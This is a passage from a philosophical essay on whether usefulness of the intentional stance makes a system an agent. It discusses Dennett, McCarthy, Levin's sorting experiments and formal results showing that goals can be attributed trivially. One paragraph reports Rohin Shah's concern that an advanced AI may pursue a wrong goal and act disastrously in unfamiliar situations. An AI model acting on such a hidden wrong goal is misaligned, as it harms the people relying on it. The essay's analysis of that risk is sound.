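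On their view, an organism faces many conditions and can behave in many ways, and a few goals explain which behaviour goes with which condition. A squirrel may dig, climb or raid a bird table, depending on the weather and what is available, but all of these serve the goal of getting food. The integration that matters here links the squirrel's surroundings to its behaviour, and a grid of gates can lack it however integrated its own parts are.

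Desmond and Huneman also think that agency avoids the theory's problem with panpsychism. They treat attributing agency as a way to explain complex behaviour, not as a claim about what the world ultimately contains. If they are right, someone who sees agents everywhere is explaining things badly, and no measurement could reveal an agent in a rock or an electron if that agent made no difference to how we explain the rock's or electron's behaviour.

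## Is a system an agent whenever it is useful to treat it as one?

A dog runs to the door when its owner picks up the lead, and the owner explains that it wants a walk and thinks it is about to get one. The explanation works even though the owner knows nothing about the dog's brain. Interpretivists about agency hold that this success is enough for the dog to have goals and beliefs. It is easier to attribute agency widely on this view than by arguing that electrons choose, because the view makes no claim about experience or the inner nature of matter, and anyone can check whether predictions based on goals and beliefs come true.

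### Dennett's three stances

The classic statement of the view comes from Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three ways of predicting what something will do.

To predict what a thing will do from the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of and what is acting on it. A cook does this in a simple way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In principle the method should work on anything, but for most things the calculation is far too long.

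To predict what a thing will do from the design stance, we ignore what it is made of and assume it will work as its designer intended. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by checking the time it is set for, without knowing whether it runs on springs or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or if someone has cooled it with liquid helium, and we then have to predict its behavior from physics.

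The intentional stance is for cases where even the design is too complicated or unknown. It goes like this:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe. As a rule, credit it with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within its reach.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the list starts with survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain.
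4. Predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

One starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, then lowers the standard as the evidence requires. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or poor lighting.

The method is so familiar that its power is easy to miss. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so anyone who assumes that the player wants to win can ignore nearly all the others. The method also works on mammals, which is why people can design traps for them, and on clams, which stay shut until they are convinced that the danger has passed. Dennett applies it to apple trees, advising people in places with late spring storms to plant varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way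 to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best.

Dennett holds that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in great detail, the system is a believer in the fullest sense and really is an agent. Most people would say that a dog really has beliefs and that an apple tree only behaves as if it did, but Dennett declines to sort cases this way because he thinks the task would be either endless or arbitrary.

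### The lectern and the Martians

Everything seems to qualify as an agent by this standard. Dennett's own example is the lectern in a lecture room. Suppose it is perfectly rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will not move.

Dennett answers that the story about the lectern adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and they chose its beliefs and desires to fit. This answer matters because people can tell a similar story about anything, and there is even a theorem that every system can be described as an agent in some way. The answer also excludes electrons, since saying that they want things adds nothing to the law of repulsion.

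But if the lectern isn't an agent because treating it as one doesn't help us predict it, agency seems to depend on how much the observer already knows. A tenant might find it helpful to credit a thermostat with beliefs, while an engineer who understands the device has no need to. De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, argue that people attribute intentions to chatbots partly because they can't see how the programs work, and compare users to the audience at a magic show. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay that defends Dennett, accepts much of this. It says that someone who fully understands a system's mechanism will see agency only as one possible way to model it.

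Robert Nozick objected to Dennett's view by imagining Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians can predict what will happen on Wall Street by tracking the particles, without supposing that a broker wants anything. If the observer's needs determine whether something has beliefs, it seems that people would not have beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

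Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something real. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone. But that broker, or a different one, could have placed the same order with different movements, and the market would have gone on in the same way. All these movements share a pattern that only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can see.

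He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and say that someone is coming home early, is bringing the boss to dinner, and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating a huge number of events, including exactly when the driver brakes to avoid a collision five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

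On Dennett's view, people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. This is what he means by calling beliefs real patterns. The patterns are imperfect, because people forget things and contradict themselves, and sometimes two interpretations fit a person's behavior equally well. He thinks that in such cases there is no fact about which one is right.

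The reply handles the Martian case, but it changes the view. Ignorance may explain why people take the intentional stance, as De Santis and Rizzi suggest, but it can't explain why the stance succeeds when it does. If the pattern explains the stance's success, agency consists in the pattern, and usefulness is only a sign of agency.

### McCarthy's thermostat

The simplest system to which anyone has seriously ascribed beliefs is a thermostat. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who invented the term "artificial intelligence", describes one in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979). It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that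 the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even beliefs about whether the heat is on or about what it believes.

The philosopher John Searle found McCarthy's claim absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite of the exaggerated claims people have made for computers, and says he admires McCarthy's courage.

McCarthy's claim is more modest than it sounds, because he distinguishes between attributing a belief legitimately and attributing it usefully. The attribution is legitimate if it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admits that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and says he chose the example partly to provoke people. But he also notes that thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms,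 while the same three beliefs can be attributed to all of them, which is a small version of the pattern in the broker's orders.

This vocabulary can be useful, as it was when McCarthy's own house became too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had been trying to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. An engineer could have listed the same possibilities in terms of sensors and valves, but McCarthy's description distinguishes a system with wrong information from one that can't act on the information it has, and a person repairing the system needs to know which it is.

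McCarthy also limits how widely to attribute beliefs, with a rule to attribute only the fewest that account for what a thing does. A stone that just lies there gets none. Complexity alone isn't a reason to attribute beliefs, since a car is more complicated than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car believes. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, compares the thermostat to the number one. People who only dealt with single objects wouldn't bother with numbers, but a theory of numbers has to include one, and on this scale a stone would be zero.

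A thermostat has no idea what a room is, so it is still odd to say it believes the room is too cold. McCarthy replies that the words belong to our language, not to the thermostat. Dennett goes further and removes the words, so that the thermostat believes only that some A is too F, and that if it wants A to be less F it should do K. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so very little about it is specific to heat.

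Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also lets it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without reorganisation, until in practice only one interpretation fits it. At that point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He finds no sharp dividing line between the thermostat and a person, though he thinks the difference of degree is so great that we learn very little about the inside of a person by understanding the inside of a thermostat.

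This is a good account of how beliefs could become more definite by small steps, but it doesn't show that the series has to begin with the thermostat. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with much of Dennett's picture but wants a stricter minimum requirement, which he calls the unity condition. One example is the prediction that an animal "will go after that rabbit somehow". A fox may creep, sprint or dig, and each action has its own detailed physical explanation, but only the goal unites them. In a thermostat, one mechanism explains everything it does, so there is nothing for the goal to unite. McCarthy could say that the goal unites different makes of thermostat, but each thermostat on its own would still fail Bennett's test.

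### Levin's programme

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has turned the argument from usefulness into a research programme called the Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME). In *TAME video my recording trimmed*, a recorded talk, he says that it is very close to Dennett's intentional stance. He thinks scientists should ask how much agency something has, and answer by finding out which tools best predict and control it. He considers it a mistake to ask whether the thing is *really* an agent.

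Levin rejects a sharp line for much the same evolutionary reason as Clifford, but he concludes only that agency comes in degrees. The argument supports that conclusion much better than it supports mind-stuff. A quality that comes in degrees can still be absent altogether, as one of Levin's own examples suggests. A vacuum flask keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, and one might ask how it knows which to do. Levin says "know" is the wrong word because a model without any knowledge in it explains everything the flask does.

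The emphasis on control is his main addition to Dennett. He arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. One has to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does. One can change a thermostat's goal by turning the dial, without rewiring it. Rewards and punishments are enough to change a dog's behaviour, and people trained animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about nerves. A person may change course on hearing a good reason. The further along this scale a system is, the less one needs to know about its inner workings to influence it.

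Levin thinks most scientists are too afraid of seeing goals where there are none, an attitude he calls "teleophobia". He argues that missing a real goal can be just as bad, because it means giving up a way to control the system. His main examples come from the growth of bodies. If a salamander loses a leg, its cells build a new one and stop when the leg is complete. In tadpoles with scrambled faces, the eyes and mouth move by unusual routes to roughly the right places as the animal becomes a frog. If groups of cells have something like a set point for the shape of a body, a doctor might one day change the set point and leave the cells to do the rest, which would be far easier than directing each cell.

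To compare very different agents, Levin asks how large their goals are in space and time. He calls the region a creature's goals can cover its "cognitive light cone". A tick cares about the concentration of one chemical close by, a dog never worries about what will happen in the next town in two weeks, and a person can be sad that the sun will burn out. The measure depends on which states a creature works to bring about, not on how far it can sense. We have to decide what a system's goals are before we can measure them, so we can't use it to determine whether the system has goals.

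None of this shows whether a regenerating leg has experiences. Levin mostly sets consciousness aside in the talk and asks how well a system finds its way to a goal, especially whether it can temporarily move away from the goal in order to reach it, as an animal does when it walks around a fence to get to something on the other side.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Living cells are so complicated that some undiscovered mechanism might always explain what they do. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) therefore looked for the same abilities in a system too simple to contain an undiscovered mechanism. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, they used sorting algorithms, short procedures for putting numbers in order that every computer science student learns.

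Normally one central program moves the numbers about. Zhang and colleagues made each number a "cell" that follows its own rule:

- In **bubble sort**, a cell changes places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
- In **insertion sort**, a cell moves left past a larger neighbour, but only once everything to its left is in order.
- In **selection sort**, each cell has a target position, at first the far left, and swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger.

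They also "froze" some cells, which then no longer moved when the rule required it. Other cells could still push some of the frozen ones aside, but not the rest.

The arrays of a hundred cells sorted themselves. If comparisons count as steps along with swaps, the usual centrally run bubble sort needed about 1.5 times as many steps as the new version, and the usual insertion sort about twice as many. The new selection sort needed somewhat more steps than the old one. With frozen cells, the new versions ended up with fewer numbers out of order than the old ones did. When other cells could push the frozen ones, the new bubble sort left an average of 0, 0.8 and 2.64 numbers out of order with one, two and three frozen cells.

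Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "unexpected competencies" in their title to mean abilities that nobody wrote into the rules. One is delayed gratification, where an array sometimes became less sorted for a while before it became more sorted. Their score for this is the size of the recovery minus the size of the setback, divided by the size of the setback. In bubble sort the score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. It also rose with more frozen cells in insertion sort, from 1.1 to 1.19, but there was no clear trend in selection sort. Zhang and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the backtracking is a response to obstacles and not just random wandering.

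A small example suggests that the apparent delayed gratification comes from the choice of measure. The paper measures sortedness by the share of cells larger than the one before, counting the first cell automatically. By that measure, the array 2, 4, 1, 3 starts at 75%. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, and sortedness falls to 50%. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 3, 4, and it rises to 100%. The setback was 25 points and the recovery 50, so delayed gratification is (50 − 25)/25 = 1. Another way to measure progress is to count all the pairs of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. That count goes 3, 2, 1, 0. Each swap in bubble or insertion sort removes exactly one such pair, so by this measure the array never moves away from its goal. Frozen cells do change the order in which the swaps happen, but nothing in the array is accepting a loss for the sake of a later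 gain.

The other unexpected ability is clustering. Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed different rules and found that cells with the same rule tended to end up side by side for part of the run, although no cell could detect which rule another was following. About half the cells should have a neighbour of their own kind by chance at the start. A fairer comparison is with runs in which all the cells followed the same rule and only the labels differed, because the peak of a fluctuating number will always be above its average. These are the peak values:

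| Mixture | Same rule, two labels | Two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The effect is statistically clear but modest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cells with a faster rule reach their places first and are therefore together until the slower ones catch up. Cells could cluster this way without any preference for their own kind. A pure selection sort needed about 1,100 swaps, against roughly 2,450 for bubble and 2,480 for insertion. When the researchers allowed repeated numbers, so that clusters could last without spoiling the order, the clusters did last in the two mixtures that included selection sort. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, which are about equally fast, clustering peaked early.

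Outside critics make a related complaint. In the March 2026 forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim describes being amazed by the clustering until hearing Brett Hall criticise it on the podcast TokCast. The objection is that giving every number its own local rule replaces the original algorithm with a crowd of simple agents built by the researchers, and everyone already knew that such crowds can do surprising things.

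This is fair about clustering, which needs cells with different rules, but less fair about delayed gratification, since Zhang and colleagues found some of that in the ordinary centrally run algorithms too. The more serious problem is that, by Levin's own test, it is hard to see what crediting the array with patience adds. The rules for each cell are a few lines long and predict everything that happens, just as the simple model of the vacuum flask does. Levin could answer that nobody had thought of freezing cells or mixing rules until somebody looked at the array as if it were trying to do something. That would make the vocabulary useful for suggesting experiments, but it doesn't make the array an agent.

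### Triangles and evil spirits

People may see agents too readily for usefulness to be a reliable test of agency. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. They asked one group of 34 viewers to write down what happened, and only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, and often told a story about a bully and a couple trying to get away.

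Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review several explanations of this habit. In one, the psychologist Justin Barrett proposes that people evolved to overdetect agents because missing a real one is more dangerous than seeing one that isn't there. Mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator wastes a little time, but the opposite mistake can be fatal. If he is right, people's impression that something is an agent is weak evidence that it is one.

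Dennett and Levin can reply that they judge an attribution by whether it makes successful predictions, not by first impressions, and that many attributions fail this test. For example, McCarthy recalls that people once thought lightning struck churches because God was displeased with the congregation or because evil spirits were attacking. The remedies were prayer and exorcism, which didn't work, though lightning rods took about a hundred years to replace them. Dennett's electrician also spoke as if lightning wanted something, but his remedy was to give it an easier path to the ground, which does work.

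The film is a harder case because treating the large triangle as an agent helps predict it. A viewer who thinks the triangle is a bully can guess quite well where it will go next, but this works because Heider and Simmel planned every movement in advance. The agency was theirs and not the triangle's. Placing an obstacle in front of the triangle would show this, since a bully would go round it, whereas a triangle in a film can only repeat the same path. Prediction alone therefore isn't enough to locate an agent, and Levin's demand for control, or at least for interference, improves on watching.

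Freire and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Understood this way, the stance is a sensible way to talk to a chess program and makes over-attribution harmless, but it can't support the claim that agency is widespread. Dennett takes a different position in *True Believers*, where he holds that systems whose behavior can be predicted from the intentional stance really are believers.

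### New situations

A goal that fits everything a system has done so far may still give the wrong prediction when circumstances change. McCarthy's 1983 article quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if the control is on a radiator it will "think" the whole room is hot and let the bed get too cold. On an ordinary night, we would predict the same behavior whether we said the control wants the sleeper to be comfortable or wants its own sensor to be at a certain temperature. When the control is on a radiator, only the second goal gives the right prediction, and we need to know roughly how the control works to know this beforehand.

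Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in response to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. People who worry about advanced AI often argue that it may do something disastrous and unlike its earlier behaviour because it will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if "it has a goal" just means that the intentional stance has predicted its behaviour well, the argument has a gap, because all the successful predictions concern situations in which nothing disastrous happened. Shah asks why the stance should also predict well in a new situation, and thinks the answer has to come from something other than past predictions, such as the system's mechanism or how its designers trained it.

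One reply is to count a system as an agent only if the intentional stance would keep working in unfamiliar conditions. This fits Dennett's idea of real patterns, which are supposed to support predictions as well as summarise the past. But it concedes Shah's main point, because nobody can tell from past success alone whether a system meets this stricter standard. This rarely matters with people and dogs, since everyone has seen them cope with many new situations and knows that they have broadly similar brains. There is much less evidence about a strange machine or a clump of cells in a dish, so calling it an agent may only describe what it happened to do while someone was watching.

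### What makes the interpreter an agent?

Usefulness is always usefulness to someone. Suppose a thermostat has a goal only because I find it helpful to treat it as having one. Choosing a stance and making predictions are things agents do, so it seems I must be an agent before the thermostat can be one. If I am an agent only because someone else finds it useful to treat me as one, then that person needs an interpreter too, and so on without end.

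People interpreting each other can't explain where their agency comes from, because if each person has only the agency that the other confers, neither has any to begin with.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests that people interpret themselves. My sense of being an agent would then arise when one part of my mind models the rest as something with beliefs and desires, much as it models other people. This may well be right as psychology. But is the part that does the modelling an agent too? If it is, something must interpret it in turn, and the regress continues inside my head. If it is just a mechanism, then something without goals can do the interpreting, and it is unclear why having such a mechanism should make anything an agent.

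Another way to stop the regress is to say that I am an agent in my own right, while everything else is an agent only as long as I find it convenient to call it one. This has some appeal, because I don't seem to learn that I am going to the kitchen for milk by watching my legs and looking for the best explanation. But the view is very close to solipsism about agency, with an added convention for describing everything else. It has the same weakness, since nothing about me explains why I should be the only exception.

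A reviewer of *Grokking the Intentional Stance* avoids the exception by denying that there is any fact about whether something is really an agent, and holds that this matters most when one applies it to oneself. This view treats everyone equally, but it gives no reason to attribute agency to anything, and so no reason to attribute it widely.

Dennett's answer about the Martians works better here than his claim that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, which a solipsist could accept. Something is an intentional system because the stance would work if someone took it, whether or not anyone does. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and in the same way a clam on a planet without observers could have its few beliefs about danger. No interpreter has to come first, so there is no regress and no privileged mind.

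This solution requires giving up the claim that agency exists for an interpreter. A system is then an agent because of a pattern in its behaviour, and the usefulness of treating it as one is a way to detect that pattern. Which patterns we care about may still depend on human interests, as Dennett allows, but whether a given system has the pattern does not depend on me. If a thermostat has it, the thermostat's agency is as independent of my opinion as my neighbour's is, though the thermostat has far less agency.

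## If a goal can be read into any system, does the attribution say anything?

If a system is an agent because of a pattern in its behaviour, we need to specify the pattern. An obvious candidate is that the system does whatever would best achieve some goal, given some beliefs about its surroundings. A dog that runs to the door fits this pattern, because running to the door is a good way to get a walk if the owner is about to leave. But every other system fits it too, because it is a theorem that any behaviour best achieves some goal, given some beliefs. Dennett's lectern, for example, can be described as wanting above all to stay where it is. The triviality objection is that attributing a goal to a system tells us nothing about it, because no system could lack one.

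### Policies and imagined worlds

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, make the objection precise. They imagine a theorist studying a system, such as a robot somebody else built, to find out whether it behaves as if it were an agent. They leave open whether a true agent would need something more.

At each time step, the system produces an output and receives an input. Its policy describes what it would do after every possible sequence of inputs, with probabilities wherever its behaviour is random. The theorist knows the whole policy, which is a generous assumption because real observers see only what a system happens to do. Rohin Shah's worry about new situations doesn't arise, because the theorist already knows what the system would do in them.

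The theorist then imagines a world that receives the system's outputs and sends it inputs. At each step, this world may also produce a success signal, which the system never sees. McGregor and colleagues call such a world a teleo-environment, and it represents both beliefs and a goal. The system "believes" that the world works this way and "wants" success to happen at least once; further successes make no difference. The imagined world needn't resemble the real one, because agents can be wrong about the world they are in.

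Write S(π, ε) for the probability that a system with policy π succeeds at least once in the imagined world ε. The policy is optimal for that world if no other policy does better:

S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′

When this holds, the system behaves exactly as an ideally rational agent with those beliefs and that goal would, and McGregor and colleagues call the attribution permissible. For example, turning left at a fork is optimal for a mouse if there is cheese on the left and its goal is to get the cheese. It is also optimal if there is a cat on the right and the mouse's goal is to get away. To infer either an agent's beliefs or its goal from its choices, we need to know the other.

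### A rock with a purpose

McGregor and colleagues find that every system has at least one permissible attribution. This is easiest to see in an imagined world where success never happens. Every policy there has a success probability of zero, so every policy is optimal, whether it belongs to a rock, a coin or a person.

This seems like cheating, because nothing the system does in that hopeless world matters. One could demand that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one, so that anyone who knew the goal could work out exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues say that the imagined world then "specifies" the policy. The hopeless world specifies no policy. But the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that every deterministic policy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, is specified by some world, and that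 no other policy is.

Suppose, for example, that a rock outputs 0 at every step, whatever happens to it. Imagine a world in which success has a probability of 1/2 at each step as long as all earlier outputs were 0. After any other output, success is impossible forever.

The rock fails only if its luck is bad at every step. The chance of that over n steps is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the rock succeeds with probability 1. Now take a system that behaves like the rock at first but outputs 1 at step 3. It gets a chance of success at steps 1, 2 and 3, because all its outputs before each of those steps were 0, and it gets no chance afterwards. Its probability of succeeding is therefore

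1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

A system that first deviates from the rock's output at step k succeeds with probability at most 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. Waiting until step 10 raises this limit to 1023/1024, still less than 1. Deviating only occasionally doesn't help either. A system that outputs 1 at step 3 with probability 0.1, and otherwise copies the rock, succeeds with probability 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9875. The rock's policy does better than every other, so the rock is the unique optimal agent for this goal.

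Any value strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 1/2, and McGregor and colleagues use 3/4. If success were certain at the first step, later behaviour wouldn't matter and many policies would tie.

The same construction works for a deterministic system that responds to its inputs. For a thermostat, we can imagine a world that sends "cold" or "warm" at random, where success remains possible only as long as the heating has turned on after every "cold" and off after every "warm". The world has to send both inputs, because otherwise the system's response to the missing one wouldn't affect success. In this world, the thermostat is a perfectly rational agent whose only goal is to behave like a thermostat.

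McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent in this way would rarely if ever be useful. The imagined world copies the system's rule and adds a punishment for breaking it, so anyone who knows the goal already knew the rule. They still describe the result as a kind of "no-go theorem". If an agent is just a system that is optimal for some goal, then agents have no special feature in their behaviour that an observer could detect.

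The rock's goal isn't the only one that fits. Another is to win a raffle in which each 0 earns a ticket and each 1 earns nothing. A ticket earned at the first step wins with a probability of 1/4, one earned at the second step with 1/8, one earned at the third with 1/16, and so on. Outputting 0 for ever is again the only best policy, because every 1 gives up some chance of winning. But under the first goal, a single mistake is fatal and the rock is certain to succeed. In the raffle, a mistake loses only one ticket, and the rock will probably fail, because its chance of ever winning is only about 42%. We couldn't tell from any observation of the rock which goal it has.

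Some attributions are still informative despite these results. The claim that the rock has a particular goal in a particular world can be false, even though the claim that it has some goal can't. For example, the rock isn't optimal in a world where success requires a 1. When an imagined world specifies a policy, describing that world conveys exactly as much about the system's behaviour as describing the policy. The rock's goal is therefore redundant rather than meaningless. To be useful, an attribution would have to convey the same information more briefly or in a form that is easier to apply.

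### Why no goal singles out a fair coin

A fair coin outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, and no imagined world specifies it. To see why, look only at the first toss. Half the time the coin starts with 0 and half the time with 1, so its chance of success is the average of the chances of two other policies. One always outputs 0 first and then tosses as before, and the other always outputs 1 first and then tosses as before:

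S(coin) = ½ S(0 first) + ½ S(1 first)

The coin can't be the only optimal policy, because its probability of success is the average of the other two policies' probabilities, and an average can't be higher than both. If the two policies succeed with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the coin succeeds with a probability of 0.7 and the policy that starts with 1 beats it. If both succeed with a probability of 0.7, all three tie. The same reasoning applies to any system that ever acts randomly. McGregor and colleagues also prove that, in any imagined world, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any given random one.

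Unique specification would therefore be a very odd test of agency, since a rock would pass it while a hare that zigzags at random to escape a fox would fail.

### Beliefs that fit together over time

One might hope that the silly attributions fail over time. Agents revise their beliefs when they get new evidence, and perhaps there is no sensible way to revise the beliefs attributed to the rock.

McGregor and colleagues prove that this hope fails too. If a policy is optimal for an imagined world, then after any step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that world. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, but it must also assume that success hasn't happened yet, even though the system can't see whether it has.

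They explain the addition with the example of an agent that has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step and entering place X, and a 10% chance of failing and entering place Y. The two places look the same, but another success in X would require action A, while success in Y requires action B. The agent is probably in X, but it should still choose B, because if it is in X, it has already achieved its goal and nothing it does now matters. The rock's imagined world, updated in this way, is exactly the same after any number of 0s as it was at the start.

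One could also look inside the system. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) assign each of a machine's internal states a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for some hidden feature of the world. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, updating the old state's belief on that input by Bayes' rule gives the new state's belief.

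Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that keeps track only of d, the number of heads it has received minus the number of tails. We can interpret the machine as working out which of two coins somebody is tossing, one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that lands heads one third of the time. If the odds start even, each head doubles the odds of the first coin and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2ᵈ to 1. When d is 3 they are 8 to 1, and another head makes them 16 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. But the same machine can also be interpreted as comparing a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time with one that does so a quarter of the time. The odds would then be 3ᵈ to 1, and they would also update correctly. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's internal workings alone can't determine which interpretation is correct.

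Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn, but their approach does rule out other interpretations for some machines. Suppose a machine has finitely many states and can move from any state to any other after any input. Each state could then follow either a head or a tail, so it would have to represent what a reasoner should believe in both cases. This is possible only if heads and tails are equally good evidence for everything, in which case the machine learns nothing. A machine with finitely many states can therefore have a nontrivial interpretation only if some inputs make some changes of state impossible. A rock with a single internal state can have only beliefs that no input changes.

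Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals to this account. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden, inputs give clues to it, and the reward for each action depends on it. A machine counts as solving such a problem if its beliefs update consistently and its output is always the best action given those beliefs. In their example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, and the machine gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. They interpret the number as the probability that the machine assigns to one of two hidden states, and 0.1188 as the point where the best action changes.

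The machine's beliefs don't have to be true, and it never receives the reward, which exists only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo contrast their test with Dennett's, which is whether treating something as an agent improves predictions. They assume that the physical workings are known and ask whether the interpretation is consistent with them.

This drops the requirement that Dennett used to dismiss the lectern, and the trick used for the rock works again. For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a world whose hidden state copies the machine's internal state and changes in the same way with each input. We can then interpret each internal state as certainty that the world is in the matching state, and define the reward so that whatever output the machine actually gives there is the best one available. Under this interpretation, the machine updates its beliefs correctly and always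 acts optimally. Looking inside the machine has limited which beliefs we can attribute to it, but the goal is as contrived as before.

### Putnam's automata and Chalmers's reply

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

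An automaton that alternates between states A and B can be matched to a rock sitting on a beach for four minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because its temperature and the forces on it keep changing. We can therefore define "A" as any condition it was in during the first or third minute, and "B" as any condition it was in during the second or fourth. The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton does. The same method works for longer programs. Putnam used this argument against functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having states with the right organisation. If a rock has every such organisation, organisation can't be what makes something a mind.

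David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. An object implements an automaton only if it *would* also have followed the automaton's rules in other circumstances. If someone had kicked the rock during the second minute, its next condition might not have been one of those labelled "A".

Chalmers found that this requirement alone isn't enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings could still implement any automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore also required the automaton's states to have parts, like the contents of a computer's memory, with a separate part of the object corresponding to each. A rock would be extremely unlikely to meet these conditions by accident, so this seems a good answer to Putnam.

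Appealing to what a system would do in other circumstances doesn't answer the triviality objection about goals, because a policy already includes that. The rock would output 0 after a kick, as it does after anything else. Putnam gets his result by grouping the rock's physical conditions artificially, whereas the result about goals comes from inventing a world around the rock. Someone could therefore hold that there is a definite fact about which program a thermostat runs, but not about which goal it has.

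The natural counterpart to Chalmers's reply would be to limit what we can invent by requiring the imagined world to match the real one. Work on the free energy principle, a theory that attributes beliefs even to some non-living systems, tends to tie those beliefs to a system's actual surroundings. But if the match had to be exact, no agent could ever be mistaken about the world. An exact match also wouldn't stop us from attributing a goal to the rock, since we could describe the beach with perfect accuracy and still say that the rock succeeds only if it goes on behaving as it does.

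### Penalising complicated goals

The natural complaint about the rock's goal is that it is contrived. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this complaint into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent has a goal and chooses outputs that serve it, perhaps with some mistakes. If neither description has a head start, Bayes' rule gives

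P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Here M_g is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all the candidate agents, and M_d is the average over all the candidate devices. If the behaviour is nine times as probable for agents as for devices, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.9.

The averages give simpler candidates more weight. In the most general version, a candidate that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so ten extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of about a thousand. "Always output 0" is a very short rule. The rock's contrived goal must include that rule plus a success signal and a penalty, so it gets less weight and the rock is classified as a device.

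Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to some of Dennett's examples. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but that doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws do. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is simpler to describe by its goal. "It wants to win" is very short, whereas the part of the program that proposes moves is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

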